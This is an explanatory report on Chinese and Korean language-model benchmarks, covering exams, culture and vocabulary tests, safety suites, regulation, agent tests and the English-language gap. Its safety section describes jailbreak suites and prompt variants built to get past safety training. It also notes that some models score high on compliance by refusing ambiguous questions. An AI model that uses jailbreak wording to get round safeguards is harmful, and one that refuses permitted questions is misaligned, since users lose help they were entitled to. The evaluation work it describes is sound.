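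KMMLU-Pro also reports how many licences a model would earn. Most licences require an average of 60% and at least 40% in every subject. (Son and colleagues give 80% as the usual pass mark for KMMLU's licence exams, which looks too high as a general rule.) In 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 78.1%, and passed 10 of the 14 exams. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using its reasoning mode, scored 77.7% and passed 12. No model tested passed the other two, which were for public accountants and for judicial scriveners, who handle registrations and court documents.

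Three models, including o3-mini, scored above 85% overall on the pharmacist exam but failed it because they scored too low in the subject on Korean law. Hong and colleagues found the same weakness in law when they compared KMMLU-Pro with a professionally translated MMLU. Scores on the two benchmarks were similar in medicine but much further apart in law.

A "pass" does not mean that a model could qualify for the profession, because the benchmark leaves out nearly all questions with images and the essay papers, which are a separate stage of the exam for some licences.

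The scores can also depend on the language of the instructions, even though the questions are always in Korean. Llama 4 Scout scored 58.1% with English instructions and 28.7% with Korean ones. The grading program searched for the Korean word for "answer", but the model kept ending its replies with the English words "The best answer is", so the program probably missed many of its choices. For models like this, Hong and colleagues reported the better of the two results.

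### Scores in 2026

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives newer scores on these benchmarks, all from tests Upstage ran itself. The last column is for Ko-GDPval, a private benchmark Upstage created to test Korean office work.

| Model | KMMLU-Pro | CLIcK | HAE-RAE Bench | Ko-GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 | 78.4 | 90.7 | 73.8 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.9 | 89.2 | 73.1 | 85.0 |
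| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.1 | 89.6 | 69.4 | 59.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 69.1 | 78.4 | 61.7 | 81.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.9 | 53.5 | 38.5 | 68.3 |
| Solar Open 1 | 64.0 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 3.4 |

The only closed models in the table are small, cheap ones, so it does not show what the strongest models can do. Three of the six already match o1's KMMLU-Pro score from 2025. Those three are within a point of each other on that test and within 1.5 points on CLIcK, where they score around 90. Both tests will probably be of little use for comparing larger models.

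Solar Open 2 beat its predecessor by 14 points on KMMLU-Pro, which uses questions from professional exams, but by only half a point on HAE-RAE Bench, which tests knowledge of Korean words and history.

In the same report, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87.0 on a Korean medical exam but only 38.5 on HAE-RAE Bench. Upstage does not explain the gap, which could come from a lack of cultural knowledge or from answers in a format that the grading program did not accept.

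### What a translated test cannot ask

Korean has two sets of numerals, a native one and one borrowed from Chinese, and speakers use both to tell the time. Suppose a test asks how to read 3:30 aloud in everyday speech, with these options:

1. 세 시 삼십 분 (*se si samsip bun*)
2. 삼 시 삼십 분 (*sam si samsip bun*)
3. 세 시 서른 분 (*se si seoreun bun*)
4. 삼 시 서른 분 (*sam si seoreun bun*)

*Se* and *seoreun* are the native Korean words for three and thirty, and *sam* and *samsip* are the Sino-Korean ones. Korean speakers tell time with native numerals for hours and Sino-Korean numerals for minutes, so the first option is correct. The question doesn't work in English because all four options become "three thirty". Translating English questions into Korean, however well, would therefore never produce this item.

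Honorifics are also a problem for translated tests. "Grandmother is eating her meal" could be translated as 할머니가 밥을 먹는다, which is grammatical but disrespectful in many settings, or as 할머니께서 진지를 드신다, which is polite. The polite version changes the particle after "grandmother", the noun for "meal" and the verb. A translated test can check that a model understands either sentence, but not that it knows which one to use.

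KITE, a 2025 benchmark of Korean instruction-following, has models write their own answers to both general and Korean-specific instructions. A model may therefore fail for using the wrong numerals or level of politeness, even if its answer makes sense.

KoBALT, also from 2025, tests knowledge of the language itself with 700 multiple-choice questions on 24 linguistic phenomena. The best of the 20 models tested at launch got 61% right. It scored 66% on meaning but only 36% on word structure and 31% on sounds. Korean spelling does not show many sound changes; 국물 ("broth"), for instance, is spelled *guk-mul* but pronounced *gungmul*. A model trained only on text must infer such rules from written descriptions, so the low score on sounds is unsurprising. It may also matter little for a chatbot that only writes.

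### Short factual questions: KoSimpleQA

*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) is a Korean counterpart to SimpleQA, with 938 short questions on Korean culture, from traditional holidays to television shows. People wrote the questions, whereas a language model drafted those in Chinese SimpleQA. Each question had to have one right answer that didn't depend on anything after 2023, and at least one of four strong closed models had to get it wrong.

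The team tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best was Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B, with 31.6% correct, or 34.0% when it reasoned before answering. Llama 3.1 70B scored 15.6%. On the English SimpleQA the order was nearly reversed, with Llama first among the model families and Naver's model eighth. Some authors work at Naver, which is a reason for some caution about its model's first place. But Kanana 1.5, a 2.1-billion-parameter model from another Korean company, Kakao, also beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, 14.6% to 10.5%.

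Ko and colleagues then translated the questions into English, so that only the language changed. Naver's model fell from 31.6% to 8.5% correct and declined to answer 44.9% of the questions. With reasoning turned on, it answered almost all of them and got 15.3% right, so the model already contained some of the answers it had failed to give. Qwen3 32B, by contrast, did better in English, with 14.5% correct. A low score on questions in one language therefore does not prove that a model lacks the facts.

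Most models were also badly overconfident. They often gave a confidence near 100% for answers that were wrong.

### New words: KoNeoBench

*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,785 new words that entered Korean news between 2020 and 2024. Software flagged over 1.6 million candidates, nearly all of them typing errors or fragments. Dictionary experts picked out the real new words and added others by hand. The four tasks are to fill a gap in a sentence with the right new word, work out which words a blend came from, assign a word to a category and write a dictionary definition.

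The blends are the hardest. 호캉스 (*hokangseu*), a holiday spent in a hotel, combines "hotel" with the French *vacance*, and *danmato* combines the Korean for "sweet" with "tomato". Speakers can cut words almost anywhere to make a blend, so a model has to guess the missing parts from sound and meaning. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the nine models on this task, with an F1 of 50.0. The other eight scored between 9.8 and 43.8. GPT-5.4 also led on filling gaps, with 66.2% correct. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 on samples of both tasks.

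GPT-5.4 did much better on definitions, scoring 7.5 out of 10 when given only the word and 8.7 when also given a sentence containing it. Gemini graded the definitions and gave slightly higher marks than a human expert who marked 250 of them. The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.71, which is high enough to compare models whose scores are far apart.

Specialising in Korean did not guarantee a high score. LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 24.1 on the blends, about the same as the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B, which scored 23.6. Lee and colleagues also found that every model did slightly worse at filling gaps when the options included the particle that follows the word. English has no such particles, so an English benchmark could not have shown this.

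### Knowing a fact and applying it: KLEAR

A wrong answer to an exam question does not show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use it. Kim and colleagues examined 7,340 questions from CLIcK, KMMLU-Redux and KMMLU-Pro and found that 61% needed only recall. The share ranged from 51% in KMMLU-Pro to 74% in KMMLU-Redux. GPT-5.4 classified the questions, and on a sample of 60 it agreed with two human annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other.

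One KMMLU-Pro question asks which statement about splitting a company's shares is correct. The correct one is that a split needs a special resolution of the shareholders, and anyone who remembers the rule can pick it out. A harder question on the same rule might describe a company whose board announced a split and sent out new share certificates, and ask whether the split is valid. The test-taker would have to notice that the shareholders never voted.

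KLEAR, released in November 2026, consists of 287 questions of this harder kind, selected from 1,964 candidates. For each source question, GPT-5.5 listed the facts needed to answer it and then wrote new questions that used only those facts. At the lower of two levels, the tested model has to judge whether a single rule applies to a case. At the higher level, it has to decide which of two or more competing rules governs. To be included, a question had to pass a check by GPT-5.5, a weaker model had to get it wrong, and it had to pass a final check by people.

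| Model | One rule to apply | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| K-EXAONE | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| A.X K1 | 56.4 | 37.3 |
| Solar Open | 41.0 | 28.2 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 25.6 | 23.4 |

The three Korean models, K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open, scored low partly because Kim and colleagues built the test from source questions that at least two of the three had answered wrongly. No other model in the table had this disadvantage. GPT-6.1 Sol may have had a small advantage because an earlier OpenAI model wrote the questions and decided which answers were right.

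The comparison within each model is more reliable. Given the relevant facts, seven of the eight models got at least 83% right at the lower level. Many errors remained at the higher level, and further hints about how the rules fit together raised every model's score by another 3 to 15 points. On a matched set of 30 source questions and their variants, misapplied knowledge accounted for 37% of the Korean models' errors on the source questions and 77% at the higher level. Training on more Korean text would probably do little to reduce such errors.

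### Private tests and the state programme

Korean developers also write tests that nobody else can run. KT evaluated Mi:dm 2.0 on several of its own, and the model led on them. KT chose the questions itself, as DeepSeek did for its private tests.

Upstage's report lets readers estimate how much private tests can affect comparisons between models. Solar Open 2 has the highest average across nine Korean benchmarks, 85.4, compared with 84.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 80.8 for GPT-5.4 mini. Three of the nine are Upstage's own private tests. Without them, the lead over DeepSeek hardly changes, but the lead over GPT-5.4 mini shrinks from 4.6 points to about 1.

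Most of that difference comes from Ko-GDPval, which has 170 tasks from 58 occupations. For each task, a model produces a document or spreadsheet, which is graded against a list of criteria for that task. Upstage had also generated similar Korean office tasks to train Solar Open 2, so the model was well prepared for the format. This is a sensible way to build a product for Korean offices, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar work. Upstage reports that the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 86.9, compared with 86.8 for its own model.

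Korean benchmarks could have counted for at most 15 of the 100 points in the state programme's August 2026 round, because only the government agency's tests could have included any. A team that raised its KMMLU-Pro score might have gained no points unless those tests covered similar material.

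## How scarce are Chinese and Korean benchmarks now?

Exams and short factual questions are plentiful in Chinese and no longer rare in Korean, although the best models already score close to the maximum on several of these tests. Both languages also have a fair number of tests for harmful answers. Korean has few public tests of agents, and most tests of dangerous capabilities are in English.

### Counting the papers

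Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count, in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They collected language-technology papers posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2021 to 2024, used a small language model to discard irrelevant ones based on their abstracts, and checked the rest by hand. This left 2,024 papers with labelled datasets in languages other than English.

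English still came first, appearing in almost 1,000 of these papers, because multilingual tests usually include it. Chinese came second, ahead of Spanish and French. Wu and colleagues do not name Korean among the leading languages. China's share of the benchmarks rose from 10.4% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024.

These counts understate English's lead, because the survey leaves out English-only tests. A paper counts once for Korean whether it has 35,000 Korean questions or only a hundred in a test that covers fifty languages. The survey also omits tests with images, and it ends before KMMLU-Pro, KoSimpleQA and most of the other recent Korean tests appeared. Tests published without a paper are not counted, which probably affects Korean more than Chinese, for reasons that the next survey makes clear.

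Wu and colleagues estimate that all these datasets cost more than $11 million, assuming 10 cents per item. This estimate is very rough. At 10 cents each, the questions in the Chinese exam CMMLU would have cost about $1,160, or less than $5 an hour for the 250 hours its annotators spent collecting them. Items that experts write from scratch cost much more, while labels scraped along with the text, such as star ratings, cost almost nothing.

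### Who makes the datasets?

*No Language Data Left Behind* (Choi, Park and Song, 2025) covers the 700 most downloaded datasets for each of Chinese, Japanese and Korean on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, as of January 2025. Because the cut-off was the same for every language, the totals cannot show which language has more datasets. The totals also include training data, not only tests.

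| | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| In that language only | 271 | 371 |
| Paired with English | 138 | 57 |
| Three or more languages | 291 | 272 |
| Made by individuals and communities | 61.6% | 79.2% |
| Made by research institutes | 27.3% | 11.1% |
| Made by companies | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| Licence allows nearly any use | 53.1% | 39.4% |
| Licence unknown | 20.3% | 35.3% |
| Linked to an arXiv paper | 17.0% | 8.9% |

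Volunteers make most of the datasets in both languages, but institutes make a larger share of the Chinese ones. The open-source community HAERAE made KMMLU, for example. Volunteers can work quickly, but they often leave out documentation. Descriptions of Korean datasets average 182 words, compared with 354 for Chinese and 678 for English. A company cannot be sure it may use a dataset with no stated licence, so some Korean datasets are less available than they look. The last row also suggests that a survey of arXiv papers misses more of the Korean work than of the Chinese.

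### Do the scores match what people prefer?

A large number of tests is of little use if the scores do not reflect how good people find the models. Wu and colleagues ran 30 models on eight translated benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. They also ran the models on CMMLU. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated. These are some of the results for Chinese:

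| Test | Origin | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school maths) | Translated | 0.86 |
| ARC (school science) | Translated | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (exams) | Written in Chinese | 0.68 |
| Global MMLU (exams) | Translated by people | 0.49 |
| MMLU (exams) | Translated by machine | 0.47 |
| XQuAD (reading) | Translated | 0.11 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that local tests are crucial. CMMLU, the local test, does score higher than the two versions of MMLU, which are the fairest comparison because they have the same format. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one local benchmark in one language. With only 30 models, the 0.49 for Global MMLU could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.72, a range that includes CMMLU's score. Two translated tests also score higher than CMMLU, so the subject of a test may matter more than its origin.

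A Korean exam may well predict Korean users' preferences better than a translated one, but this study did not run the comparison for Korean.

The benchmarks also do not match what people use models for. Writing made up 30 to 45% of the requests that Wu and colleagues sampled in six languages, including Chinese. But two thirds of the benchmark papers covered only tasks where the model picks an answer, such as classification and multiple choice. Chinese and Korean could use more tests of writing, even where exams are plentiful.

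### The safety suites

Chinese safety tests appeared soon after the first Chinese chatbots. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023), from Tsinghua University, introduced handwritten prompts and a public leaderboard with 14 scenarios. SafetyBench, also from Tsinghua, CValues from Alibaba and the bias test CBBQ from Tianjin University followed the same year. Later suites include *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), *ChineseSafe* (2024) and *JailBench* (2025), which tests models with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). *SafeDialBench* (2025) tests models over whole conversations and is partly in Chinese.

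The first Korean suites were about prejudice. They include *KoSBi* (2023) from Naver and KoBBQ, which adapts an English bias test. KorNAT tests whether a model's answers fit the values that Koreans express in surveys. Newer suites cover more kinds of harm. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han et al., 2025) describes a dataset by the university KAIST, the standards body TTA, the internet company Kakao and others. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An et al., 2026), from Korea University and KT, combines text with images. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026), from the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, covers national security. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers several countries, including South Korea.

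| Suite | Language | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench | Chinese, English | 11,435 multiple-choice questions | Seven areas, such as bias, health and privacy |
| CValues | Chinese | Prompts for 10 safety scenarios and 8 specialist fields | Unsafe answers and irresponsible advice |
| CBBQ | Chinese | Over 100,000 questions | Stereotypes in 14 social dimensions |
| *JailBench* | Chinese | 40 risk types in 5 domains | Risks listed in a government standard |
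| *SafeDialBench* | Chinese part | Multi-turn conversations | Aggression, ethics, fairness, legality, morality, privacy |
| *KoSBi* | Korean | About 34,000 pairs of contexts and sentences | Prejudice towards 72 demographic groups |
| KoBBQ | Korean | 76,048 items from 268 templates | Stereotypes in 12 categories |
| KorNAT | Korean | 10,000 multiple-choice questions | Social values and common knowledge |
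| AssurAI | Korean | 11,480 items in text, image, video and audio | 35 risks, from violence to overreliance on AI |
| KSAFE-MM | Korean | 14,135 items with images | 11 categories, such as hate, privacy and weapons |
| ROK-FORTRESS | Korean, English | 1,235 tasks | Weapons, political violence, crime, leaks of sensitive information |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Korean part | 450 prompts | Five categories, including crime and self-harm |

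Benchmark sizes are hard to compare because many items are variants of one another. The 11,350 jailbreak prompts in KSAFE-MM are ten versions each of 1,135 questions, and the 450 Korean prompts in XL-SafetyBench come from 150 questions. Variants help show which wording gets past a model's safety training, but they add little to the range of harms tested.

The local items cover harms that a translated test would miss. XL-SafetyBench includes fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean arrangement in which a tenant pays a large deposit instead of monthly rent. KSAFE-MM includes questions meant to elicit the historically unsupported claim that North Korea was behind the 1980 pro-democracy uprising in Gwangju.

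### What governments require

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that China's rules for generative AI require safe content but don't prescribe a particular benchmark. The details are in the Basic Security Requirements, a standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five areas and requires providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

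Chinese safety researchers take much of their vocabulary from this standard. CHiSafetyBench and JailBench both use categories based on it. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists the five areas that CHiSafetyBench tests: discriminatory content, content at odds with China's official values, business misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and extra security requirements for certain kinds of service.

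By December 2025, providers had filed 663 language models with the Chinese internet regulator before offering them to the public. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests models against China's content rules, using 2,100 questions from a suite by Fudan University and a government standards institute and 203 new ones on the Chinese constitution. Chinese and foreign models differed most on the constitution and on "socialist core values".

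A Chinese "safety" score can therefore mix refusing to help with crimes such as fraud, which most people in any country would want, with avoiding politically sensitive subjects, which is a matter of Chinese policy. Cui and colleagues also observe that some models reach high compliance by refusing ambiguous questions, so a high score does not mean that a model discusses sensitive subjects well. For comparisons across countries, it is better to look at these suites' categories separately.

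South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute to assess and reduce risks, but unlike the Chinese standard, it does not set out a list of test questions. The state has had more direct influence by helping to build tests. TTA worked on AssurAI, and the Korea AI Safety Institute worked on ROK-FORTRESS. Experts chose AssurAI's 35 risks from two international lists, keeping those that mattered in Korea and were practical to test. The Korean suites are therefore easier to compare with tests from elsewhere, though they may be less useful for showing that a model meets a specific legal duty.

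### What a claim of language coverage can hide

A suite can include a language but cover it badly. In August 2026, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru audited 21 safety resources for *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), assessing the French, Swahili and Hausa parts separately. One benchmark's paper reports 986 Hausa prompts, but the published files contain only 300. A Swahili dataset of 101,014 items combined three existing collections. In another project, the translation of Hausa policy documents scored 66 on a quality measure, and the developers released it despite their own pass mark of 70. Only 6 of the 25 language parts included a figure for agreement between annotators.

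None of this is direct evidence about Chinese or Korean. Of the three languages, French is closest to them in available text and research, and it did fairly well. Its main weakness was that much of its coverage came from translated English prompts, so several seemingly independent tests shared the same source. Onuoha and colleagues found that problems did not simply increase as resources shrank. Swahili had a locally written misinformation dataset because of an election in Kenya, while French had none. The audit is limited because one person graded each language part and the search for datasets was not exhaustive.

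All 1,235 tasks in the Korean suite ROK-FORTRESS started as English prompts, 739 of them from an existing English benchmark. Professional translators who were native speakers adapted them, which is much better than machine translation, but the choice of threats still reflects what the people who wrote the English prompts thought of. For KSAFE-MM, Kim and colleagues examined an English safety test and found that only 8 to 10% of its questions had any cultural content to adapt, so they built most of their suite from Korean topics.

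### Why gaps remain

Cost is the most obvious reason for the scarcity, especially of safety tests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) explain in *How I Aligned Your Model* that hiring native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive. Machine translation is cheap but does not add local context. Safety-trained language models often refuse to write or even translate harmful prompts, so researchers cannot easily automate this work.

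To get around this, they replace the harmful words in a prompt with labelled blanks, such as "illicit substance". A model then translates the harmless template and fills the blanks with local terms. The method produced more than a million prompts, but human experts agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones. A test of over-refusal built this way would therefore penalize models for refusing some requests that experts consider harmful.

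Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. Wu and colleagues cite an average lifespan of 2.6 years for popular ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks need continual updates too, because developers train new models to refuse the kinds of prompts that worked on old ones. A language can therefore have dozens of published tests but few that still separate the best models. In Chinese, for example, C-Eval and CMMLU no longer do so.

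Academic incentives probably make this worse. About 70% of the benchmarks in the survey came from universities, where researchers can publish a new dataset but usually not a yearly update of an old one. Wu and colleagues complain that teams keep solving the same problems separately. Leaderboards also need continuing work, but neither of the two dataset surveys includes a count of abandoned Chinese or Korean leaderboards, so it is unclear how much abandonment adds to the shortage.

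New tests keep appearing. Kim and colleagues released KLEAR in November 2026, and companies also build their own tests. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes KT's Korean safety test, which uses more than 30 attack techniques.

### Agents and long tasks

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, June 2026) described Korean agent benchmarks as "virtually nonexistent". Its own test has 400 web-browsing problems, of which people wrote 300 and an AI agent wrote 100.

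In one benchmark problem, the agent has to find the title of the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection published during a poet's lifetime. The poet is the one discussed in question 29 of the Korean-language section of a national mock exam from June 2018. The agent has to find the exam paper, identify the poet, put the poet's books in order and then find a table of contents. These steps are hard to skip, though each is easy to check, and much of the evidence is on Korean websites.

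GPT-5.5 solved 45.7% of the human-written problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.0%, and K-EXAONE, the best Korean model, 10.3%. On BrowseComp, the English original, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had reported scores of 84.4% and 83.4%. Some of the drop may be unrelated to the models' Korean, since the problems are different, each agent could make only ten searches per question, and all of them used the same search service, which may cover Korean sites less well. The low scores leave plenty of room for the test to measure progress.

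Chinese has better coverage than Korean. It got its own version of BrowseComp in 2025, and part of WildClawBench tests long tasks in Chinese. The closest Korean equivalent for long office tasks is Upstage's Ko-GDPval, which is private. Neither language has much to match *J-tau* (2026), a fully localised Japanese test in which an agent uses tools while dealing with a user. Browsing tests and exams can't show whether a Korean customer-service agent can choose the right level of politeness while looking up an order.

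### Dangerous capabilities

Most of the safety suites above measure whether a model gives a harmful answer. A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do if it cooperated, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. ROK-FORTRESS is the closest to such a test in Korean, with 389 tasks on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. But a model's score falls when it refuses, so a capable model that refuses may score the same as one that cannot help.

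Chinese researchers test for dangerous capabilities largely with English materials. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets a warning level for biology using WMDP, an English multiple-choice test on which experts score 60.5%. It also requires models to refuse at least 80% of the prompts in two other English tests.

This may matter less than it seems for most large models. The biology is the same in every language, and a model that learned it mainly from English papers will probably show the most knowledge when tested in English. This argument is weaker for models trained mostly on Korean or Chinese. Naver's model, for example, answered far fewer KoSimpleQA questions correctly in English than in Korean. Those questions are about Korean culture, not weapons, but the result shows that an English test can miss knowledge that a model shows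 in another language.

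## What do translated benchmarks show about the gap with English?

Suppose a model scores 90% on an English exam and 78% on an exam that Korean teachers wrote. The Korean exam may be harder, so the 12-point difference is weak evidence that the model works worse in Korean. A parallel test avoids this problem by asking the same questions in both languages. The language gap is the model's score in English minus its score in Korean, in percentage points.

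The difference between a model's scores on the English and translated versions measures the effect of language only under three assumptions, none of which holds exactly. Translation must leave the questions equally hard, the answer key and grading must work equally well in both languages, and the content must be no more foreign in one language than in the other.

Comparing the gaps of two models on the same items is safer, because a change in difficulty affects both. On one task in *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents in six languages, GPT-5 scored 81.3 in English and 78.3 in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.8 in English and 79.0 in Chinese. If the Chinese items were merely easier, both models should have scored higher in Chinese.

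### The parallel benchmarks

Most parallel tests are based on MMLU, an English benchmark of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI translated MMLU with a commercial translation program. It later used professional translators to produce MMMLU, which covers 14 languages, including Chinese and Korean.

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. It is based on MMLU-Pro, MMLU's harder successor, which has ten answer options per question and more questions that need reasoning.

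Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed *BenchMAX* to test more than exam knowledge. Its ten tasks, in 17 languages, include following instructions, writing code, answering questions about documents of 128,000 tokens and picking the right software tool for a request. For the tool task, they translated the requests but left the tools in English. For almost every task, three native speakers corrected each machine-translated item, and GPT-4o-mini chose among their versions.

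### How large is the gap?

These are some of the MMLU-ProX scores, all with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 80.7 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 73.5 | 70.5 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79.5 | 78.0 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.6 | 73.9 | 70.7 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 73.7 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
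| Gemma 3 27B | 66.5 | 60.4 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7 | 58.4 | 54.5 |

Every model in the table, including those from Chinese developers, did best in English. With nearly 12,000 questions, chance accounts for at most about a point of any gap, so nearly all of these gaps are real differences in score.

Reasoning at length seems to help most in Korean. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model and score equally well in English, but V3 scores 8.9 points lower in Korean than in English and 5.7 lower in Chinese, while R1 scores only 2.8 and 1.5 lower. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-235B cut its Korean gap from 3.9 points to 2.4 but left its Chinese gap at about 3.

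Model size has a less consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models that Xuan and colleagues tested without reasoning, the Korean gap fell from 12.5 points with 4 billion parameters to 6.3 with 32 billion, while the Chinese gap stayed just under 5. In most model families tested in BenchMAX, the larger of two models had the smaller gap only slightly more than half the time.

Huang and colleagues define their gap as an average over all the other languages:

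GAP = Σ max(*s*(English) − *s*(language), 0) / (*n* − 1)

Here *s* is the score and *n* is the number of languages, including English. If the model scores higher in a language than in English, the formula counts the difference as zero. For example, if a model scores 2 points below English in Korean and 2 above it in Chinese, the average difference is zero but the GAP is 1. Random variation therefore raises the GAP, especially on small tasks.

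Models sometimes score higher in another language than in English. Qwen2.5 did better in Korean than in English on BenchMAX's science questions, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its training data contained a lot of Korean science. The difference could also be due to chance, since the test has only 448 questions, which gives a score near 40% a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

The gap can also be small when many answers change with the language. If a model gets 10% of the questions right only in English and another 10% right only in Korean, the gap is zero, although a fifth of the results depend on the language. Huang and colleagues checked this for Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3. On most tasks, more than 75% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, in English and in the other language. Agreement was lower on science. Some answers would also change if the researchers asked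 the same English question twice, so not every mismatch is due to language.

### How has the gap changed since 2024?

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page in its developer documentation, has the best record of the gap. It gives each model's score in a language as a percentage of its English score. The table combines the current page's figures with those Anthropic published for models up to Claude Opus 4 and for the 4.5 models.

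| Model | Year | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2024 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 2024 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 96.7% | 96.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

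Anthropic does not publish the English scores on these pages. If each model scored 90 in English, the gap between English and Korean would have fallen from 6.5 points with Sonnet 3.5 to 0.4 with Fable 5.2. The smallest model of the current generation does better by this measure than the best model of 2024.

Part of the improvement may come from how Anthropic runs the test. Sonnet 3.5 had no extended reasoning mode, whereas the 2026 models ran at maximum effort. The gap may be larger at lower settings. Anthropic also left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for a given score. That is several times the gap between Fable 5.2's 99.6% and 100%, so this gap means little.

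OpenAI's figures suggest a gap of about 4 points in 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives o3 a score of 89.3 on MMMLU in both Chinese and Korean, and OpenAI's *simple evals* gives it 93.3 on the English original. Expressed as a percentage of the English score, as Anthropic reports its results, o3 scored 95.7% in both languages, close to the figures for Claude Opus 4 from the same year. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5's multilingual results as generally on par with earlier models. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, an article in the translation trade press, reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored slightly higher than o3 in both languages.

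The effort setting can also affect scores substantially. When OpenAI raised it from low to high, the score of the larger of the two open gpt-oss models rose from 75.2 to 82.9 in Korean and from 77.9 to 83.6 in Chinese.

Averages are easier to find for Google's models. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 93.2% across 16 languages. This average could be high even if the model were unusually weak in Korean.

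### Points and errors

A small gap in points can mean a large difference in errors. If a model scores 90% in English and 87% in Korean, the gap is 3 points, and the Korean score is 96.7% of the English one. But out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 100 wrong in English and 130 wrong in Korean, which is 30% more. The 30% is the relevant figure for a company that has people correct the model's mistakes.

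The effect grows as scores approach 100. o3 gets 6.7% of questions wrong in English and 10.7% in Korean, an increase of 60%. Even this increase is too low, because some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong. If 3% of the questions had wrong keys and o3 lost those points in every language, its real error rate would more than double, from 3.7% to 7.7%.

### Does translation change the difficulty?

Translation can make a question easier. Suppose an exam asks which organ pneumonia affects. The Chinese word for pneumonia is 肺炎 (*fèiyán*), literally "lung inflammation", and the Korean word, 폐렴 (*pyeryeom*), has the same two parts. Anyone who can read the question in either language can therefore find the answer in it, while the English version requires some medical vocabulary.

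Bad translation usually makes questions harder. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that OpenAI's machine translations sometimes lost subtle information, and that some kept proper names in English, which might help the model.

Xuan and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet translate each question, criticise its own translation and revise it. Another model then looked for serious discrepancies, which people checked. Professional translators rated a sample of 280 questions in each of 15 languages on a scale from 1 to 5:

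| | Accuracy | Fluency | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.70 | 4.84 | 4.92 |
| Korean | 4.90 | 4.41 | 4.97 |

An average of 4.70 means that at most 30% of the accuracy ratings for Chinese were below 5. For Korean, the limit is 10%. Even a rating of 4 allows only minor errors that do not affect comprehension, so few of the sampled questions in either language can have been badly wrong. The Korean text was apparently accurate but somewhat stiff, though each language had only two raters, and the Korean pair may just have been stricter about style.

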